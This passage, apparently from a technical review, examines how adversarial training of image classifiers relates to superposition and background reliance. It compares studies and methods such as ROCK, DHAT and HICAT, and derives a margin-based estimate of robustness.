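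Stevinson and colleagues tested this account with small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence in their input. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the features did not overlap, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before classification. They used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would change the scores of the classes it did not target. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten.

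They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that vulnerability can have other causes. On this account, the same feature may be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on which other features it overlaps with. A fragile feature therefore need not be part of the background or a fine detail.

### Whether adversarial training reduces superposition

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training might reduce it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found this in a small artificial network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstructs them:

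$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each of the 100 columns of W is the direction of one feature. The column for a stored feature has a length of about 1, so dividing the sum of all squared weights by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the approximate number of features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis trained one set of networks normally and another, the robust networks, on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. The robust networks stored fewer features per dimension. In the pair they examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust network as in the normal one.

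Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the layer outputs of the public ResNet18s, which were trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates a layer's output as a sum of a few of them. More superposition should make this approximation worse. For a given number of active directions, the approximation error was lower for the more robust networks.

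There may be another explanation for this result, although Gorton and Lewis could think of none. If a robust network discards fine distinctions, so that its channels rise and fall together more than before, a few dictionary entries could approximate its output well regardless of how much the remaining features overlap. The lower error is therefore reasonable evidence that the representations became simpler, but weaker evidence about superposition.

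Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a different conclusion with another measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated each dictionary entry's share p_i of the total activity and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

Here N is the number of units in the layer, and ψ above 1 indicates superposition. Four equally active entries give F = 4. If one entry has 70% of the activity and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6.

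Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained networks of many sizes on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. With two classes, the effective number of features as much as doubled, while with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Single-hidden-layer networks with eight units lost features on every task, but those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. The researchers conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, whereas one short of capacity has to drop some.

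In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while the number in the later layers grew as much as fourfold. When the researchers made the network a quarter as wide, the growth in the later layers disappeared.

These findings may be compatible with those of Gorton and Lewis, who used a ResNet18 trained on 1,000 classes. A network of that size is probably short of capacity on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10, so it should lose features on ImageNet and gain them on CIFAR-10. However, Bereska and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and the two measures aren't interchangeable. F can rise without any new features if activity spreads more evenly over the existing ones. Bereska and colleagues also warn that F depends on the quality of the autoencoder and is best used for comparisons. It is too early to assume that every robust network has less superposition.

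### Which features disappear

Background reliance depends more on which features a network drops than on the number of features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, studied which features are dropped in the same kind of artificial network, again with 100 features and 20 dimensions. He first gave all the features equal strength. The robust network dropped more features than the standard one at four levels of sparsity, chosen from the range where the effect was consistent.

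Elimadi then made 30 features strong by multiplying their values by 6.0 and the other 70 weak by multiplying theirs by 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels. The standard network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. He concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to store.

The match is perfect, but the experiment's design makes that likely. The attack budget was a tenth of the average input size. At the highest sparsity level, the published settings imply a budget of about 0.9. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can create or erase one. A strong feature is at least 5.4 when active, so the attacker can change it only slightly. Dropping the weak features also raises the network's squared error, which it is trained to minimise, by only a little, because a strong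 feature can contribute up to 900 times as much to that error as a weak one.

The experiment therefore shows what happens when one group of features is far too weak to survive an attack and contributes little to the loss, but not that real networks contain two such distinct groups. Elimadi acknowledges that the network reconstructs its input instead of classifying it, and leaves tests on real models to future work.

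Even if the result holds for photographs, it is about the strength of a feature's signal, not its location. As with the loss of texture, a network could lose weak patterns from both the ship and the water, so its reliance on the background could rise or fall.

Bereska and colleagues propose training one sparse autoencoder on a standard and a robust network together, so that both share a dictionary of features. This would show whether the robust network modifies the standard network's features or replaces them. With object outlines, researchers could also sort the features by where they are active and see whether adversarial training removes more object features or more background features. A brief search found no study that has sorted a robust model's autoencoder features this way.

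### Embeddings as a sum of object and background

It may also be possible to separate object from background without identifying individual features. An embedding is the list of numbers with which a network represents a whole image. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested whether the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its object and its background. For an object image a, a background image b and a composite ab that shows the object on that background, the score is

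$$S = \frac{v_{ab}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\|v_{ab}\|\,\|v_a+v_b\|}$$

where v is an embedding scaled to length 1. A score of 1 means that the embedding of the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. These are the average scores over 300,000 composites of random objects and random backgrounds:

| Training | Vision transformer, base size | Vision transformer, large | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
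| SigLIP 2 (images and text) | 0.91 | 0.90 | No model available |
| CLIP (images and text) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet labels, 1,000 classes | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet labels, about 21,000 classes | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| MAE (images only) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| DINOv2 (images only) | 0.66 | 0.64 | No model available |

The embeddings of models trained on images with text come closest to a simple sum of object and background. They clearly retain the background, which may be one reason it misleads these models. Averaging the embeddings of one object pasted onto different backgrounds supports this description. As the number of backgrounds grew, the average moved closer to the text embedding of the object's class and further from those of the backgrounds.

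The score does not measure how much a model relies on the background, though. If the object and background embeddings are at right angles, a network that ignores the background completely, so that v_ab equals v_a, scores 1/√2, or 0.71. A network that ignores the object completely gets the same score. Most of the models without text training score close to this value, but that doesn't show which part, if either, they neglect.

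A score can also be high because all images have similar embeddings. If every pair of embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.7, even three unrelated pictures would score 0.76. The researchers note that natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space of such models. Subtracting the average embedding first would remove much of this effect.

### A test that appears to be missing

None of the encoders in the table had adversarial training. (When *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* calls an encoder robust, it means robust to changes of background.) The same idea could nevertheless provide a more direct test of robust classifiers than any in this section. Researchers could paste every object in a set onto every background in another set, and split the last-layer output for each composite into four parts:

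$$z_{ab} = \mu + o_a + b_b + r_{ab}$$

Here μ is the average over all the composites, o_a is the average deviation from μ for object a, and b_b is the average deviation for background b. The remainder r_ab captures the effects of particular combinations, as when a unit responds only to a hull surrounded by water. Because a ResNet computes each class score as a weighted sum of these units, the score splits into the same four parts. Researchers could then measure how much of the variation in the "ship" score comes from the object, the background and their combination.

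This split would show whether adversarial training strengthens the background part or only weakens the object part, which cannot be distinguished with relative scores such as RFS. It would also separate what a network encodes from what it uses, since a background part can be large in the last layer but have little effect on the class scores. The test could be run on the public ResNets with the objects and backgrounds of ImageNet-9, without new training.

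## Experiments that change background reliance and measure robustness

Researchers can also test the reverse effect by changing how much a classifier can use the background and then attacking it. If using the background makes a classifier harder to fool, that is a reason to expect adversarial training to encourage it. Some results suggest that background use increases robustness and others that it reduces it, partly because most of these experiments change other things as well.

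### A colour cue in CIFAR-10

Moayeri and colleagues added an artificial spurious feature to CIFAR-10. They raised every red value by 0.25 in most images from the first five classes and every green value by the same amount in most images from the other five, then gave the remaining images the opposite tint. They varied the ratio of images with their class's usual tint to images with the opposite one. At 1:1 the tint carries no information about the class, and at 19:1 it indicates the correct half of the classes 95% of the time. They trained a ResNet18 in the standard way on each version of the dataset, then attacked it on test images with the same link between tint and class.

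A stronger link raised both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. The difference in accuracy between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. Brightening or darkening images instead of tinting them also raised accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy.

A small attack can't erase this tint. To make it ambiguous, an attacker has to close the gap of 0.25 between red and green. The smallest change that does this lowers every red value by 0.125 and raises every green value by 0.125. It requires an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, which is four times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, or an ℓ2 budget of about 5.7 (0.125 × √2,048) on a 32 × 32 pixel image.

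The tint also helps with the hardest distinctions, because it separates the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) from the other five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks). A network that relies on the tint is therefore less likely to confuse a cat with a dog or a car with a truck, and the attacker has to push the image towards a less similar class.

The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect, because clean accuracy has less room to rise than accuracy under attack. A standard network's response to the tint may also be fragile, so that an attacker can fool the network without removing the tint. But the experiment shows that a spurious feature can make a network more robust as long as the feature stays correlated with the class.

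### Matching backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Moayeri and colleagues also used the backgrounds of ImageNet-9 as a more realistic cue. They fine-tuned one version of each pretrained network on MIXED-SAME, which has matching backgrounds, and another on MIXED-RAND, which has random ones. They then attacked each version on the type of images used to fine-tune it. For the robust networks, they used the norm and budget of the original adversarial training.

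Every network was more accurate with matching backgrounds, both on clean images and under attack, and the gain was nearly always larger under attack. This is better evidence than the colour experiment because the cue is natural and many of the networks were trained to resist attacks.

However, the two versions of each network were attacked on different test images. The result shows that an informative background makes an image harder to attack, but not that a network that uses backgrounds is more robust than one that ignores them when both are attacked on the same images. Attacking both versions on both kinds of images would test this, and would also show how much robustness the version that uses backgrounds loses when the background is misleading.

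### Adding a scene network

Akumalla, Haney and Bazhenov (2020), in *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness*, added context by combining two ResNet18s, one trained on ImageNet to recognise objects and the other on Places365 to recognise scenes. A new final layer received 512 units from each. They tested the combination on 24 classes from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, using photographs in which the object's bounding box covered at most half the picture.

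The attacks used the single-step fast gradient sign method. As they grew stronger, the object network's accuracy quickly fell to chance, while the scene network's fell more slowly. The combined classifier's accuracy under attack was between the two, and on clean images it matched the object network's. On CIFAR-10, where backgrounds are less informative, the combined classifier was only marginally more accurate under attack than the object network. The scene network's clean accuracy there was about 60%, compared with 85% for the object network, and the combined classifier's final layer gave the scene network little weight.

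This is weak evidence that context itself improves robustness, because Akumalla and colleagues computed the attack on the object network alone. An attacker who knew about the scene network could have targeted both networks. Adding a second object network with different training, instead of a scene network, might also have helped against an attack computed only on the first.

The same problem affects their most striking result. They penalised large weights on the object network's units, which made the combined classifier rely more on the scene network. With a strong penalty, it outperformed an adversarially trained network at every attack strength. But the penalty works by shifting the decision to the scene network, which the attacker does not target.

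### Classifying isolated objects

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, removed context by cropping 1,130 ObjectNet photographs around the object. He attacked ImageNet networks on both the whole pictures and the crops. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a ResNet152 classified 2.4% of the whole pictures and 10.6% of the crops correctly. Cropping also enlarges the object, though, and these networks were already 20 to 30 percentage points more accurate on crops without an attack.

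To test each network on the kind of image it was trained on, he then fine-tuned three ResNet18s on ten COCO classes, one using whole photographs, one using crops and one using segmented objects on a dark background. On clean images, they scored 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%. The network for segmented objects was also the most accurate under one-step and five-step attacks. Its advantage grew with the attack budget, so its 13-point lead in clean accuracy over the network for whole photographs probably doesn't fully explain the result. However, the test set had only 300 images, and none of the networks had adversarial training.

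Accuracy rose further when Borji deleted the part of the perturbation that fell on the background. This is expected, because it leaves the attacker only the object's pixels, which make up about 19% of the image on average in these photographs. A real defence would first have to find the object in an already attacked image, and the attacker could target that step too.

The network for segmented objects also never has to separate an object from its surroundings. A classifier that receives whole photographs and ignores the background has a harder task, so Borji's results don't show how robust it would be.

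### Recognising objects by their parts

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, built a classifier that has to find the object itself. Their system, ROCK, learns from outlines of object parts:

1. A network labels each cell of a 28 × 28 grid as background or as a part of some class, such as a bird's head.
2. For each class, the system keeps the largest connected area of every part it has found.
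3. It checks whether the parts touch as they should. A bird's head, for example, should touch its torso.
4. Each correct link adds to the class's score, with more weight for links that are common in the training images, and the class with the highest score wins.

Background cells add nothing to the score directly, although the network can still use the surroundings when it decides what a cell shows.

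The researchers also tested simpler versions, which help to separate the effect of finding the object from that of finding its parts. The table gives accuracy under a 40-step attack on two datasets with part labels, without adversarial training. The first row is an ordinary classifier with nearly the same network:

| What the network learns from | Pascal-Part-C, clean | Pascal-Part-C, ε = 1/255 | PartImageNet-C, clean | PartImageNet-C, ε = 0.5/255 |
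|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 80.0% | 5.4% | 66.3% | 23.1% |
| Outlines of whole objects | 82.2% | 14.4% | 66.0% | 24.9% |
| Outlines of parts | 84.8% | 19.4% | 69.8% | 27.9% |
| Outlines of parts, plus rules about links (ROCK) | 80.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 31.3% |

Clean accuracy hardly differs between the first two rows, which makes this a better comparison than Borji's. Learning to separate the object from the background raised accuracy under attack by 9.0 points on the first dataset but only 1.8 on the second. Most of ROCK's advantage came from the parts and the rules, so that advantage isn't mainly evidence about backgrounds.

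A rule either matches or doesn't, so it gives an attacker no useful gradient, and this alone can make a defence look strong. Li and colleagues therefore designed five attacks that work around the matching step and report the most damaging one in each setting. They also used a version of AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, that was adapted to ROCK.

ROCK's advantage over an ordinary ResNet50 was smaller when both were trained adversarially. With the usual projected-gradient training, ROCK scored 26.8% on Pascal-Part-C under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the ResNet50 scored 25.4%. With a stronger training method, the scores were 31.7% and 26.3%. Learning from parts therefore still helps robust models, but the size of the benefit depends on the training method.

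### Subtracting the evidence from the background

*Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2024; published at ICCV 2025) modifies an adversarial training method called UIAT. UIAT uses inverse adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make the network more confident in the correct class. It trains the network to give an attacked image the same output as the inverse example.

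Zhang and colleagues claim that this teaches the network to rely on the background. As they strengthened the inverse perturbation, the UIAT network's saliency maps overlapped more with the background, but their overlap with the foreground was no better than for ordinary adversarial training. The claim is therefore about a difference between two kinds of adversarial training, not between robust and standard models. "Foreground" here means the area that a saliency map marks as important, rather than a human outline of the object, so if the map misses the stern of a ship, the stern counts as background.

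Their method is called Debiased High-Confidence Adversarial Training (DHAT). For each training image it works as follows:

1. Make an adversarial example and an inverse adversarial example.
2. Use a saliency map of the original image to cover the foreground of the inverse example.
3. Run the remaining background through the network and subtract its class scores from those of the whole inverse example.
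4. Train the network to give the adversarial example the probabilities that follow from the corrected scores.

A further term in the loss pushes the scores of the whole image away from those of its background.

In a made-up example with two classes, the whole image scores 8 for "ship" and 5 for "aeroplane", which gives "ship" a probability of 95%. The background alone scores 3 and 1. Subtracting these leaves corrected scores of 5 and 4, which lower the target probability for "ship" to 73%. Training on this target keeps the network from learning the extra confidence that comes from the water.

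In June 2026 a group that included the same researchers published HICAT, the follow-up method from *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*. The next table compares the three methods on the same architecture, a Wide ResNet. The robust gap is accuracy under attack on the training images minus accuracy under attack on the test images:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (8/255) | CIFAR-10, robust gap | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, AutoAttack (4/255) | ImageNet, robust gap |
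|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIAT | 82.9% | 52.2% | 7.9 | 62.6% | 40.2% | 14.7 |
| DHAT | 84.0% | 53.1% | 3.5 | 65.9% | 41.7% | 9.5 |
| HICAT | 85.9% | 54.6% | 2.9 | 67.1% | 42.9% | 8.7 |

The gains under attack are small but consistent. The robust gap, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a measure of spurious correlations, measures overfitting of any kind, and other constraints on the network could also reduce it. The choice of mask provides better evidence that the background matters. In HICAT's own experiments, replacing its saliency maps with outlines from SAM, a general segmentation network, raised accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 54.6% to 56.1%.

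*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* argues that DHAT subtracts too much, because context helps with some classes and misleads on others. When the researchers removed the backgrounds from 50 images of each ImageNet class, accuracy fell for many classes and rose for a few. HICAT therefore subtracts only a fraction w of the background's scores:

$$w(x) = \frac{1-b(x)}{2}, \qquad b(x) \approx \frac{p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')}{|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')|}$$

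Here p is the probability that a separate network assigns to the correct class y, x is the whole image, and x′ is the image with noise in place of the object. A small network learns to predict b, so its estimates can also lie between −1 and 1. The researchers interpret a positive b as a sign that the background is helpful or neutral.

I don't think b measures that. It is positive whenever the classifier is more confident with the whole image than with the background alone, which mainly shows that the object is informative. A ship on water might score 0.9 with the object and 0.4 without it, and a ship in a meadow might score 0.6 and 0.01. Both get a b of about 1, so HICAT would keep the background's scores for both, even though the meadow is misleading.

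Varying the weight seems to help. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.0% with w fixed at one half, 53.7% with one weight per class and 54.6% with one per image. But the gain may not come from HICAT distinguishing helpful context from harmful context. Neither study replaced the backgrounds of its test images to check whether the trained networks depended less on background.

### Training methods without a test under attack

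Core Risk Minimization, which Singla and colleagues proposed along with their noise test on ImageNet, is meant to make networks rely on core features. Its best version raised accuracy on images with random noise outside the core region from 52% to 63.9%, but nobody appears to have published results for these networks under adversarial attack.

Background swapping, a more direct method, pastes the training objects onto other scenes so that the scene no longer predicts the class. Software can now automate this. Fine-tuning ImageNet-9 networks on MIXED-RAND comes close to testing background swapping under attack. However, the networks' lower accuracy under attack was measured on images with random backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether the training itself makes a network easier to fool.

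### When context helps against an attack

A simple calculation shows how these results could fit together. Let the margin m be the score of the correct class minus that of its closest rival, and let g be the sum of the absolute derivatives of this margin with respect to every pixel value. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can lower the margin by about εg. If both quantities are split into an object part and a background part, the largest budget that the image can withstand is roughly

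$$r \approx \frac{m_{obj}+m_{bg}}{g_{obj}+g_{bg}}$$

This is exact for a linear classifier and only an approximation for a deep network. Using the background raises r if m_bg/g_bg is larger than m_obj/g_obj, which means that the background provides more evidence for each unit of sensitivity. These are made-up values for a photograph of a ship:

| What the classifier uses | Margin | Sensitivity g | Largest budget withstood |
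|---|---|---|---|
| Ship only | 2 | 100 | 5.1/255 |
| Ship and the broad colour of the sea | 3 | 120 | 6.4/255 |
| Ship and the fine texture of the sea | 3 | 200 | 3.8/255 |
| Ship and the broad colour of a meadow | 1 | 120 | 2.1/255 |

The colour of the sea helps because, like the tint in CIFAR-10, it is hard for an attacker to change. The texture of the sea is also a correct clue, but using it helps an attacker more than it helps the classifier. Standard networks probably use many such fragile patterns, which could be one reason why removing the background helped in Borji's experiment. Adversarial training should stop a network from using most of them, so the background cues that a robust model still uses are more likely to help.

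An experiment that tests only one attack budget can miss the effect of background reliance on robustness. For the ship at sea, using the colour of the water changes whether the classifier is right only at budgets between 5.1/255 and 6.4/255. The classifier is right at 3/255 and wrong at 8/255 whether or not it uses the water.

In the meadow, a cue that normally protects the classifier makes it easier to fool. Moayeri and colleagues kept the link between cue and class in their test images, so their networks rarely faced this problem. DHAT may show a milder form of it. On CIFAR-10, adding the robust gap to the test accuracy gives an accuracy on attacked training images of about 60% for UIAT and 57% for DHAT. DHAT is therefore less accurate than UIAT on attacked training images but more accurate on new ones, as one would expect if it gave up cues that predict the class only in the training set.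 Those cues need not all be in the background.

The norm of the attack could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Under an ℓ2 budget, the two sensitivities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their sum. If the sea's texture is as fragile as the ship, as in the table, using it raises the largest ℓ2 budget the classifier can withstand by about 6%, instead of lowering it by 25% as under ℓ∞. Borji, Li and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues all measured robustness with ℓ∞ attacks, so their methods may help less, or even do harm, against ℓ2 attacks.
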